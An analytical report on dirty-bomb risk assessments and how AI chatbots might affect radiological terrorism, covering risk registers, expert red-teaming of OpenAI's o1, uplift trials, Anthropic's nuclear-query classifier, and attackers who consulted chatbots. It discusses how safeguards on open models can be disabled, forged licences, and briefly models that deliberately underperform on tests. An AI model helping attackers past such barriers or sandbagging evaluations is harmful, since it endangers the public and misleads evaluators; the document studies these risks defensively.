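The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) does not rate the risk of a dirty bomb in either the terrorism section or the weapons of mass destruction section of its annual threat assessment. It lists weapons of mass destruction among its top concerns, but that section covers states' nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. It considers a lone attacker already living in the United States the most likely terrorist threat at home. The assessment dates from March 2026, eight months before the reports of an Iranian plan,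 but the agencies did warn that Iran would probably try again to attack Americans at home and abroad if its government survived and could rebuild.

An older American assessment, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft, rated radiological attack separately, as one of five kinds of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It took its estimates of likelihood, casualties and economic losses for these attacks from a 2011 terrorism assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, but the public description leaves out the numbers.

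| Assessment | Treatment of radiological attack | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2026 | Own entry for a dirty bomb | 30 deaths; about 13 billion francs; plausibility index |
| Britain, 2026 | Merged with other CBRN attacks | Three entries, from limited to catastrophic |
| US intelligence, 2026 | No separate rating | None |
| US homeland risk assessment, 2015 draft | Own entry | Numbers withheld |

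The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which Congress requested, concludes that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon, because radioactive material is easier to get than the material for a nuclear explosion. The risk to life would be "dramatically lower", but the economic effects would still be significant. The National Academies also write that non-state groups face "fewer barriers" to an attack with a dirty bomb or on a nuclear facility, and that the technical obstacles to both dispersal and exposure devices are much lower than for a nuclear bomb.

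Rating a dirty bomb as more likely than a nuclear bomb is well founded, since a nuclear bomb needs material that few states produce. But the chance of a dirty bomb attack could still be very small, and the National Academies also consider nuclear terrorism as a whole improbable. They give no public estimate of the probability, though a classified annex supports their findings.

### Why the ratings are uncertain

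With no attacks to count, the historical record allows almost any rating. Suppose a country has had no dirty bomb attack in 30 years. The highest constant risk that would still leave a 5% chance of such a quiet record works out, over a two-year period, at

$$1 - 0.05^{2/30} \approx 18\%$$

That is a score of 4 on the British scale. The record is therefore weak evidence against a score of 5 and is no help in choosing among the other four. Officials have to rely on intelligence, failed plots and expert opinion.

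Asking more experts helps less than it seems to. BABS involved 265 in its latest analysis of all hazards, using workshops and the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Experts on radiological terrorism tend to know the same few cases and have often read the same studies, so their errors are correlated. If $n$ experts are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is worth only as much as

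$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. The correlation here is invented, because nobody can measure it without attacks to check the estimates against. The British government brings in people from industry, charities and universities to avoid groupthink. This probably helps with the estimates of damage, where a hospital manager or an economist knows things that a security official doesn't. It is less use for judging terrorists' intentions, as most of the evidence is secret.

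Secrecy also distorts what governments publish. The 2023 British register grouped some of the most sensitive risks and plotted their average scores. Suppose one attack in a group has a likelihood of 0.5%, which scores 2, and another has a likelihood of 15%, which scores 4. The average score of 3 corresponds to a likelihood of 1–5%, but the chance that at least one attack happens is over 15%. Officials have a decent reason to hide which attack they fear most, but the published grid could badly mislead a hospital or council that uses it for planning.

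The choice of scenario can affect a rating as much as any estimate. Most of the deaths in the Swiss entry come from an ordinary explosion in a crowd. If BABS had put the same bomb in an empty financial district on a Sunday, there might have been hardly any deaths and similar costs. If it had scored the silent contamination instead, the entry would have changed even more, because nobody would have known when to evacuate.

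The scales handle deaths better than disruption, because deaths are easy to count, while the harm from people avoiding a district for years has to be converted into a financial estimate or a score for public behaviour. In the 2026 British register, "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The Swiss scenario's 30 deaths are within that range, but its cost is far above it. Under the 2026 method, the overall score depends mainly on the most severe kinds of harm, so the cost should push the rating up, whereas averaging all seven kinds would tend to hide it. The Swiss method avoids this problem by measuring every harm in money, but its result then depends on clean-up costs, which can change enormously with the dose limit.

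The grids are still useful for rough planning. If the Swiss cost estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the entry would move by only one damage class out of eight, and much of the preparation, such as evacuation plans and emergency shelter, is the same for several dangers. But the grids are a poor basis for claiming that the risk has risen or fallen since the last edition, unless something specific has changed. For example, BABS dropped a different threat, attacks on dangerous goods carried by rail, because new safety measures had made the scenario implausible.

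### Whether governments exaggerate the threat

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks that officials have greatly inflated the danger of nuclear terrorism. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he lists 20 tasks that a group would have to complete to set off a nuclear bomb. Even with a 50% chance at each one, it would complete them all with a probability of

$$(1/2)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}$$

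Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, reaches a very different answer. His *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) estimates how many groups might attempt a nuclear attack, how often they might try, and how likely they are to get the material and use it. With one set of illustrative figures, the model gives a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Bunn argues that a nuclear explosion would be so terrible that even a much smaller chance justifies a serious effort to secure the material.

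Each calculation has weaknesses. The tasks on Mueller's list are not independent, since a group with good engineers and a safe place to work would find many of them easier. Several groups can also try more than once. Bunn's inputs are judgements, and slightly more sceptical choices at each stage would sharply lower his estimate. The ten years without an attack are only weak evidence against his 29% figure, which implied a 71% chance of no attack.

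Mueller's chain of tasks is much shorter for a dirty bomb, but his claim about the consequences is stronger. If there were only five tasks, a 50% chance of success at each would give a one in 32 chance of completing them all. He argues that the radiation would harm few people and that alarm would do much of the damage, which officials would make worse by talking up the threat. The studies of Los Angeles and New York broadly support his claim about deaths and, less firmly, his claim about fear. But the closure in Seattle showed that calm officials could not prevent all the losses.

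Bunn's argument loses the catastrophe that justified acting on a tiny probability, and prevention has to pay its way on more ordinary terms. If the yearly chance of the Swiss scenario were 0.1%, the expected loss would be

$$0.001 \times 13.2 \text{ billion} \approx 13 \text{ million francs a year}$$

and that is the most it would be worth spending on a measure that removed the risk completely. At 1% it would be 132 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and an expensive programme aimed only at dirty bombs could easily be a waste.

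Better control of radioactive sources is easier to justify because it also prevents accidents. Accidents with forgotten sources killed people in Goiânia, Samut Prakarn and Delhi. Security against insiders also has wider benefits. The National Academies, citing Bunn and colleagues, report that Belgium's regulator tightened its rules on insiders after the sabotage at the Doel 4 reactor. Mueller's criticism applies more to warnings than to controls such as locks and registers. A government can pay to collect old sources and still tell the public that a dirty bomb's radiation would probably kill few people or none.

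## What tests and recorded cases show about help from AI

British officials rate an attack partly by how capable the attackers would be. AI could raise that rating if it let attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain technical subjects, answer follow-up questions and find mistakes in a plan. Experiments could show whether this would help anyone carry out a radiological attack, but companies and governments have published very few.

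### What uplift means

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from an AI system, compared with what that person could do without it. Someone without a chatbot still has a search engine and a library, so a chatbot that only repeats a public web page gives almost no uplift, however alarming the page is. If a person would succeed with probability $p_0$ using a search engine and $p_1$ using AI as well, the uplift is

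$$U = p_1 - p_0$$

To measure how much an AI model helps with a task, researchers randomly divide similar people into two groups, give the model to only one group, and compare the results. They can't measure the same person's performance both with and without the model, because anyone who has tried a task once has learned from it.

Anthropic has run such trials in biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that people with the model did about twice as well as the control group in one trial. But the experts who graded the plans did not broadly consider any of them highly creative or likely to succeed. So people can do much better on a test and still be unlikely to succeed in practice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial for radiological weapons.

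The result also depends on which tools the control group is allowed to use. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has used those of 2023. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools, 1.6% with chatbots already on the market and 2% with a new model. The uplift is then one percentage point over the 2021 tools, but only 0.4 points over those chatbots.

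Both figures are useful. The larger one shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the smaller one shows how much a single release adds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The larger figure matters more to a city preparing for an attack. If companies looked only at the smaller figure, each could truthfully say that its latest model adds little, even as the total risk kept growing.

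### Nine experts and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single category. A year later, the company published the most detailed public test of chatbot help with radiological weapons, as part of its assessment of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering.

OpenAI recruited nine experts in radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained and quizzed them on its four risk levels. The experts questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and judged how much it could help someone create a weapon. Of their 42 conversations, 32 received a final rating of low risk and ten received medium. Four had initially been rated high, but other experts reviewed and lowered those ratings. The version for public release refused all the prompts rated medium or high.

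OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and tested it on knowledge that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI concluded, as far as it could tell without classified information, that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon.

The test is some evidence that o1 was not very dangerous, but it did not measure uplift, because no control group attempted the same tasks with a search engine. Using experts could have biased the result in either direction. Experts know what to ask, so they may have got more help from the model than a novice would. They also know the basics, so they may have undervalued explanations that would help a novice.

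The sample was small too. If the 42 conversations were independent and none deserved a high rating, the true share of such conversations could still be as large as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/42} \approx 7\%$$

The conversations were not fully independent, since only nine people held them, so the uncertainty is greater than for independent conversations. Nearly one in ten first received a high rating, which also suggests that experts disagree about what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's published figures combine radiological and nuclear weapons, although radiological weapons are far easier to make. The o1 model dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that its result is weak evidence about current ones.

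### Why OpenAI stopped tracking the category

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made "Nuclear and Radiological" a research category. OpenAI tests major new models for risks in a separate set of tracked categories, and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it promises only to study the threats further and develop better tests. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists four other research categories, including one for models that deliberately do badly on tests.

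Most of the reasons OpenAI gives are about nuclear weapons. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, the material is very hard to get, and a private company cannot study the subject fully without access to secrets. These are good reasons to leave nuclear tests to a government, but they hardly apply to dirty bombs. One reason that does apply is that OpenAI gives priority to nuclear risks because it expects them to be much more severe than radiological ones. It still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with weapons, and it tests whether the models refuse.

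A risk can become a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which of these criteria radiological weapons fail. They would probably have trouble meeting "net new", which means that nobody could achieve the same result with the tools of 2021, because the device found near Grozny in 1998 was built without a chatbot. However, the criterion also counts a harm as new if AI puts it within reach of less capable people, and nobody has tested whether AI does this for dirty bombs.

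### Whether a dirty bomb counts as severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. That framework sets a much lower threshold, covering a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. The table applies both definitions to published estimates for an attack and to the accident in Seattle.

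| Case | Deaths | Cost | 2025 definition | Governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss railway station | 30 | About 13 billion francs | No | Yes, by cost |
| Downtown Los Angeles | No figure | Nearly $16 billion | No | Yes, by cost |
| New York, smaller source | About 800, from evacuation | $24 billion | No | Yes, by both |
| New York, larger source | About 1,500, from evacuation | $30 billion | No | Yes, by both |
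| Californian ports, more serious scenario | No figure | $41–203 billion | Only at the top of the range | Yes, by cost |
| Seattle release | 0 | $156 million | No | No |

A dirty bomb would almost certainly cause too few deaths to meet the 2025 definition. Sandia's larger evacuation estimate comes closest, but it is one of the least certain figures in the table. Most cost estimates would have to be about ten times higher to qualify. A year-long closure of the Californian ports would cost $252 billion, and strict clean-up rules in Manhattan could cost even more, but both estimates depend on governments and businesses responding very badly.

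Under the governance framework, every attack scenario in the table qualifies as severe. This seems the better standard for dirty bombs, since an attack that causes $30 billion in damage should count as severe. But the framework's tests don't match its definition. It lists CBRN attacks among the risks it covers, including help with acquiring and releasing radiological material, and then sorts models into three tiers of capability. A model in the lowest tier gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts. The descriptions of the two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, so a model that gave a novice substantial help with a dirty bomb would not clearly fit any tier. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models for radiological and nuclear risks.

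### What Anthropic tests and what it publishes

Anthropic does not test its models for radiological or nuclear risks itself. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, NNSA, the agency that removes caesium irradiators from American hospitals, has tested the company's models for these risks since February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gives the company only general scores and guidance.

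NNSA is probably better placed than any company to run these tests, because its staff know what a weapon would require and can use classified information. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests found that AI gave any uplift, or how much of the testing dealt with radioactive sources rather than nuclear bombs. There are strong reasons to keep the questions and answers secret, but the reasons are weaker for the overall conclusion, because saying whether a model gave novices meaningful help with radiological weapons would reveal very little sensitive information.

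Anthropic's main thresholds also no longer include radiological weapons. The Opus 4.6 card still described thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. The *Risk Report* of the same month covers four threats, but the only weapons among them are chemical and biological. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is also limited to those two kinds of weapons.

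Anthropic's documents on its newer models also give no information about whether the models could help with radiological weapons. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, May 2026) describes weapons tests for chemical and biological risks. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) has no section on radiological or nuclear risk, and Anthropic's October 2026 summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 do not mention radiological weapons. These omissions do not mean that NNSA has stopped testing.

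Anthropic does not explain why it left radiological weapons out, but its criteria for choosing threats suggest a reason. It gives priority to threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood and in which AI plays a clear role. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Dirty bombs have never been used and would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic, so a company with limited time can reasonably put biology first. Past rarity would be a poor guide if attacks have been rare mainly because plotters lacked knowledge that a chatbot can supply. Recorded plots give little support for that explanation, since in most of them nobody had any radioactive material.

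Governments have published little more. In a 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers with very different levels of skill. The report was a policy assessment, not an experiment. President Biden had requested it in an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Workshops on AI and nuclear security in Vienna later that year did not cover radioactive sources.

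### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

A company can watch for people who ask for dangerous help even if no one has measured uplift. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA had spent a year testing Claude and then given Anthropic a list of warning signs NNSA could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, and NNSA checked the labels.

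The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. These figures show what the test set looked like. If a share $h$ of the prompts was concerning, then

$$0.948h + (1 - h) = 0.962$$

which gives $h \approx 0.73$. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore concerning, whereas in real use almost every conversation is harmless. If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier could pass all 80 and still wrongly flag up to 3.6% of harmless conversations.

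Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem across millions of conversations. Suppose ten conversations in ten million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would flag nine or ten of the concerning ones along with about 10,000 harmless ones, and a person or another system would have to sort them.

Anthropic found some false alarms when it began using the classifier on a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming requests from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the invented prompts, although a real plotter's requests might not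 be as alarming.

It is unclear whether any of this covers dirty bombs. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a trade newsletter, connected the classifier with information about dirty bombs, but Anthropic's announcement does not support that. It describes a tool for spotting nuclear weapons development and does not mention radiological material. A radiological version would probably be harder to build because it would have to tell dangerous conversations apart from many more harmless ones. Hospital staff, welders, students and people living near a contaminated site all have ordinary reasons to ask about radioactive sources.

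### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The recorded cases involve conventional explosives. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He had shot himself just before the explosion. Las Vegas police concluded that he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and the sheriff said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings about harmful activities.

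In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators found that Bartkus had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. They accused Daniel Park of supplying him with materials. Park died in custody the following month, so the accusation never went to trial.

Both cases show that attackers use chatbots, but neither shows how much the chatbots helped. Livelsberger was an experienced special forces soldier, and Bartkus allegedly had a human accomplice. Nobody knows what either man could have done with just a search engine. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, investigators will find them on more attackers' phones, even if chatbots don't make attacks any easier. Cases in which a chatbot's refusal made somebody give up would probably never come to light.

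Neither man is known to have sought radioactive material, and there is no publicly known case of anyone using a chatbot to plan a radiological attack.

That absence is only weak reassurance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If radiological plots have continued at the earlier rate of 2.6 a year, there should have been about

$$2.6 \times 4 \approx 10$$

since then. Some would still be secret, and in others the authorities may not have examined or disclosed what the plotters asked a chatbot. With so few cases, even a doubling in the number of plots would be hard to distinguish from chance.

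## Which obstacles AI could lower

Because there is so little direct evidence, any estimate of how AI could change the risk has to start from the obstacles an attacker would face. An attacker must want to use radioactive material, know enough to do so, get hold of a source, survive working with it and avoid discovery. The binding barrier is the obstacle whose removal would most raise the chance that an attack succeeds. The risk could rise sharply if AI lowers that barrier, but would change little if AI lowers an obstacle that most attackers could get past anyway.

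### The five obstacles

AI can affect intent mainly through propaganda. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools and that propaganda is the most common use of these tools so far. Brobst expects AI to help terrorists mostly with guns and explosives. If he is right, AI might make a dirty bomb less attractive by comparison, since people who considered radioactive material have usually chosen conventional weapons already. Nobody has measured whether AI changes terrorists' choice of weapon.

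Of the obstacles to a dirty bomb attack, chatbots could do the most to lower lack of knowledge. The idea of a dirty bomb is public, but a chatbot could help someone turn it into a workable plan by answering questions and pointing out mistakes. In one published trial that covered radiological weapons, people with little or no scientific training wrote attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only ordinary internet access (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Of the four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), only the radiological one met the study's test for material uplift, by a small margin.

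This is evidence that AI can help a beginner plan. But nobody carried out the plans, and the experts graded each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. A better plan for the later stages doesn't help someone who never gets a source. The developers then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

AI can do less to help someone obtain a radioactive source, because a chatbot can't supply one. It could help indirectly, by gathering scattered public information or making a deception more convincing. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that experts at a series of workshops on nuclear facilities expected AI to help attackers mostly with choosing a target and planning. Someone would probably still have to get inside the best-protected sites to take a source.

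The danger of the work is harder for software to reduce. A chatbot can describe the danger of a strong source, but it can't shield anyone from the radiation. An accurate description might also deter some people. One of the two people who tried to steal radioactive material in Grozny in 1999 died, and someone better informed might not have tried. No published test shows whether such information would deter more people than it would help.

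AI could make a plot either less or more likely to be discovered. Glendon Scott Crawford's X-ray plot failed because people he had asked for money reported him. A plotter who can put technical questions to a chatbot needs fewer human advisers, any of whom might report the plot. But a chatbot can't provide money or equipment, and the company that runs it may notice the questions and keep a record of them. If the plotter instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no company sees the questions.

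### An invented example

Suppose an attack needs only knowledge and access, and that a particular attacker has a 0.8 chance of knowing enough and a 0.05 chance of getting a source. If the two are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$$

or 4%. Perfect knowledge would raise it to 5%, which is 1.25 times as high. Doubling the chance of access would raise it to 8%, which is twice as high.

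More generally, making a step with probability $p$ certain multiplies the chance of success by $1/p$. Access is the main barrier for this attacker, because guaranteed access would multiply the chance of success by 20, while AI that supplied all the missing knowledge would multiply it by at most 1.25.

The figures are made up, but the result isn't absurd. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently meant to release radioactive material. In three of them (7%), someone used the material in some way, though none was a dirty bomb attack.

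### Where the example goes wrong

The 0.8 describes someone who already knows most of what they need. A beginner might start at 0.1, which gives

$$0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

Perfect knowledge would then raise a beginner's chance of success tenfold, to 5%. That would equal an expert's chance, and neither would be higher because both would still struggle to get a source.

How much AI matters therefore depends on who is plotting. If half of all plotters were experts and half beginners, the average chance would be 2.25%, and perfect knowledge would multiply it by about 2.2. Breaking Defense lists technical incompetence and poor logistics among the major causes of failed terrorist attacks, which is some reason to think beginners are common, although the article covers terrorism in general. In the radiological cases, neither José Padilla nor Dhiren Barot is known to have had any radioactive material,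 so better technical advice would not have been enough.

AI could also increase the number of attempts. If attempts doubled and the average chance of success stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would double too. Someone who would have given up when the research became confusing might keep going with a chatbot's help. Extra attempts by beginners would probably fail more often than the rest, but they would also take up police time.

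The steps also depend on each other, since someone who knows more may be better at getting a source. If AI gave the expert perfect knowledge and doubled the chance of access, the chance of success would rise to 10%, 2.5 times the original figure. The dependence can also work against the plotter, because every attempt to obtain material could make someone suspicious.

For a group that already has a source, the main remaining obstacle may be knowledge. If Islamic State left the cobalt in Mosul alone because nobody knew what to do with it, AI could matter far more to such a group than the first example suggests. But if the group saw no point in using it, AI would change nothing. Insiders at hospitals and companies are in a similar position, although many already understand the material they work with.

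### Why AI may add little

The strongest support for this view comes from work on nuclear material. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an industry group of AI companies, concludes that an attacker's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may therefore do more good than focusing on what AI models can do. The Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

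Lackner and Kara reach much the same conclusion, but this is not independent confirmation, because the Forum paid for the workshops both papers draw on. AI companies also have an interest in hearing that the main responsibility lies with somebody else. The reasoning is still sound for a nuclear bomb, because states keep the necessary material behind armed guards and fortified barriers, which a chatbot doesn't remove.

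It carries over only partly to radioactive sources, which are kept in hospitals, universities and factories with much lighter protection. NTI calls the barriers to obtaining them "frighteningly low" where the law does not require adequate protection. Lackner and Kara say in a footnote that their question of whether AI could help someone overcome a site's security also applies to strong radioactive sources, but they left these out to keep the project manageable.

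A dirty bomb also takes less knowledge than a nuclear weapon, so AI can add less. These two differences have opposite effects, as another set of invented figures illustrates.

| | Knowledge | Access | Chance now | With perfect knowledge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 times, or 0.009 percentage points |
| Dirty bomb | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4% | 5% | 1.25 times, or 1 percentage point |

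AI multiplies the chance of a nuclear explosion by a larger factor, but it adds about a hundred times as many percentage points to the chance of a dirty bomb. The argument that material is the bottleneck is therefore a good reason to expect a small proportional change, but a weaker reason to ignore the change. A nuclear explosion would do far more damage, so the smaller increase in its probability could still matter more.

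The National Academies were more concerned in 2024, finding a "growing opportunity" for dispersal and exposure attacks. They attributed this to the wider use of radioactive materials and to new technologies, including AI. They added that these technologies could also help prevent attacks. This was a committee's judgement, with no estimate of how much AI contributes.

### Know-how, deception and hacking

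In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that much of the knowledge needed for weapons projects can be put into words, and that a language model can supply it. They disagree with people who doubt that chatbots help with weapons, who often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemistry. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and report that the models gave accurate guidance.

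If they are right, the knowledge figure for a beginner with a chatbot should be higher than sceptics assume. Current models are also much better than those of 2024. But they tested the advice itself, not whether a beginner could follow it. Gupta and colleagues list two biology trials that show the difference. In one, novices using AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In the other, 153 novices worked in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to the main result but helped modestly with intermediate steps.

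Brent and McKelvey's argument also applies less well to dirty bombs. In biology, skill may be the hardest thing to acquire, so AI that teaches it would lower the main barrier. It would not lower the main barrier for most people who lack a radioactive source. The argument applies best to the uncommon case of a group that has material but lacks expertise.

Deception deserves more attention because it can help someone get access to radioactive sources. Lackner and Kara list several kinds of AI help that worry security experts, including posing as a trusted supplier, writing persuasive messages to staff and recruiting insiders. Forged documents are also a concern, because AI can remove the spelling mistakes and odd formatting that often reveal a fake.

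How much AI helps someone forge a licence depends on how good the existing check is. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, two American sellers accepted orders from GAO's undercover investigators. A third order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent, according to the NRC. AI adds little where a check already misses ordinary fakes, but it matters more where a careful employee would have spotted a poor one. If the seller has to confirm the licence in the regulator's own records, and contacts the regulator directly rather than through details the buyer supplied, the document's appearance no longer matters.

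AI could also help with hacking, whether to collect private information or to interfere with alarms. AI models have become much better at hacking since Lackner and Kara wrote in December 2025, so their cautious estimate of AI's contribution may be out of date. Even after a successful hack, someone would still have to physically remove the source, which is dangerous, and a hospital with good locks and an alert guard doesn't rely on its network alone.

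### Rumours, hoaxes and the response

AI could make the consequences worse even if it never helped anyone obtain a source. Obtaining radioactive material is the main obstacle to a real attack, but a hoax needs none, as the closure of Kensington Gardens showed. AI makes convincing video easy to produce, and a fake could blend in with the many other threats. *What to Know About the Threat of a 'Dirty Bomb'* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that, after the reports of an Iranian plan in November 2026, a US congressman said the country receives threats "quite often".

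A forged letter from May 2025 shows how a radiation rumour can spread during a crisis. It appeared to come from Pakistan's government and described a leak at an industrial site, while news channels were speculating that India had struck nuclear installations. Alphonso (2025), in *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan*, identified it as fake from its spelling, grammar and inconsistent formatting. Soch Fact Check found that it contained garbled words and mentioned a hospital that does not exist. The IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked.

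The garbled words look like output from an older image generator, but a bad scan or careless editing could also have produced them, so the letter is weak evidence about AI. It is more useful as a lesson in fact-checking, because current AI tools make far fewer such mistakes and a fact-checker who relies on bad spelling will miss a good forgery. Checking with the IAEA, or against radiation monitors near the supposed leak, would still work.

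The London polonium survey gives a rough idea of what a rumour could do after a real release. About 10% of people felt at risk if they understood that the danger was limited to contaminated places, and about 26% if they did not. Suppose a false map convinced another tenth of the city's six million adults that the danger had spread. If the belief caused the fear, the number of additional frightened people would be

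$$0.1 \times 6{,}000{,}000 \times (0.26 - 0.10) = 96{,}000$$

The true number might be much lower, but even a small share of 96,000 people could overwhelm a testing centre.

The National Academies expect AI-enhanced misinformation to make communication significantly harder for local officials after a nuclear incident. Their *Response to and Recovery from Nuclear Incidents* (2024) adds that most people know little about radiation and its health effects, which makes false claims harder to correct. Both are expert judgements about events that have not happened.

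AI could also help responders. The National Academies suggest combining it with advanced scanners to deter people from moving radioactive material through ports and other supply routes. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, asked 15 experts from American national laboratories where AI would be most useful. The experts favoured watching cameras and alarms, defending computer networks and spotting insiders. Several ranked spotting insiders first, and they noted that door records and camera footage were of limited use in the Doel 4 sabotage case in Belgium.

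The experts were less sure about language models. Some wanted to use them to summarise documents or invent training exercises, while one saw "no clear use case". Several worried about false output that sounds confident. These opinions date from August 2025 and concern nuclear facilities, which can afford more equipment and staff than a hospital with one irradiator.

AI could speed up forecasts of where contamination will spread. A model trained on thousands of detailed simulations could produce a map in seconds, where the full simulation might take hours. But it would reproduce the errors in those simulations, and it couldn't remove the randomness of turbulence or determine how much material had escaped. A fast map that updates as readings arrive would be useful, but if it looked more certain than it was, responders could send people home too early.

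Chatbots could also answer questions in many languages, at any hour, for far more people than a telephone helpline can. London's callback service worked well after the polonium poisoning, but it needed specialists to make the calls. A chatbot that gave wrong advice in 1% of a million conversations would mislead 10,000 people. Officials could lower that risk by having the chatbot repeat advice they had approved and pass difficult questions to a person.

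### Which defence acts on which obstacle

| Defence | What it acts on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Knowledge, and some deception | Open-weight models; people who need no advice |
| Licence verification | Access by purchase | Theft, insiders and abandoned sources |
| Source replacement | Access by any route | Uses with no good substitute |
| Emergency communication | Fear, rumours and avoidable exposure | Contamination still has to be cleaned up |

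Gupta and colleagues' repeat test suggests that safeguards can work on a company's own model. But Lackner and Kara warn that malicious users can easily disable the safeguards on open models, and that some developers may not include any. Even where companies do try to protect their models, gaps remain, according to an article by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) summarises.

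In the invented example, a perfect safeguard would undo the effect of perfect advice, bringing the expert back from 5% to 4% and the beginner from 5% to 0.5%. It would therefore help most against people with little skill. Halving the chance of access to a radioactive source would halve the risk from both, whether or not they used AI. Better control of sources is also less likely than a safeguard to become obsolete when the next model comes out.

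Licence verification is the cheapest way to restrict access to radioactive sources, but it covers only purchases. American sellers of category 3 sources still don't have to check a buyer's licence with the regulator. By GAO's count, the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive material that GAO made between 2012 and 2024.

Replacement goes further, because nobody can buy, steal or abandon a source that no longer exists, but it will take far longer to reach most sources. The National Academies estimate that caesium-137 makes up only about 4% of American category 1 and 2 sources, and cobalt-60 about 90%. These percentages understate the size of the caesium programme, since one sterilising machine can hold hundreds of cobalt sources. But because most strong sources contain cobalt, most will still need guarding for many years after the last caesium blood irradiator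 has gone.

Emergency communication is the only one of the four that helps against a hoax. The National Academies recommend including social media companies in emergency plans and exercises. AI companies should probably take part too, because many people would ask a chatbot whether to stay indoors or collect their children. A filter designed to block questions about dirty bombs could also block these questions when people most needed advice.
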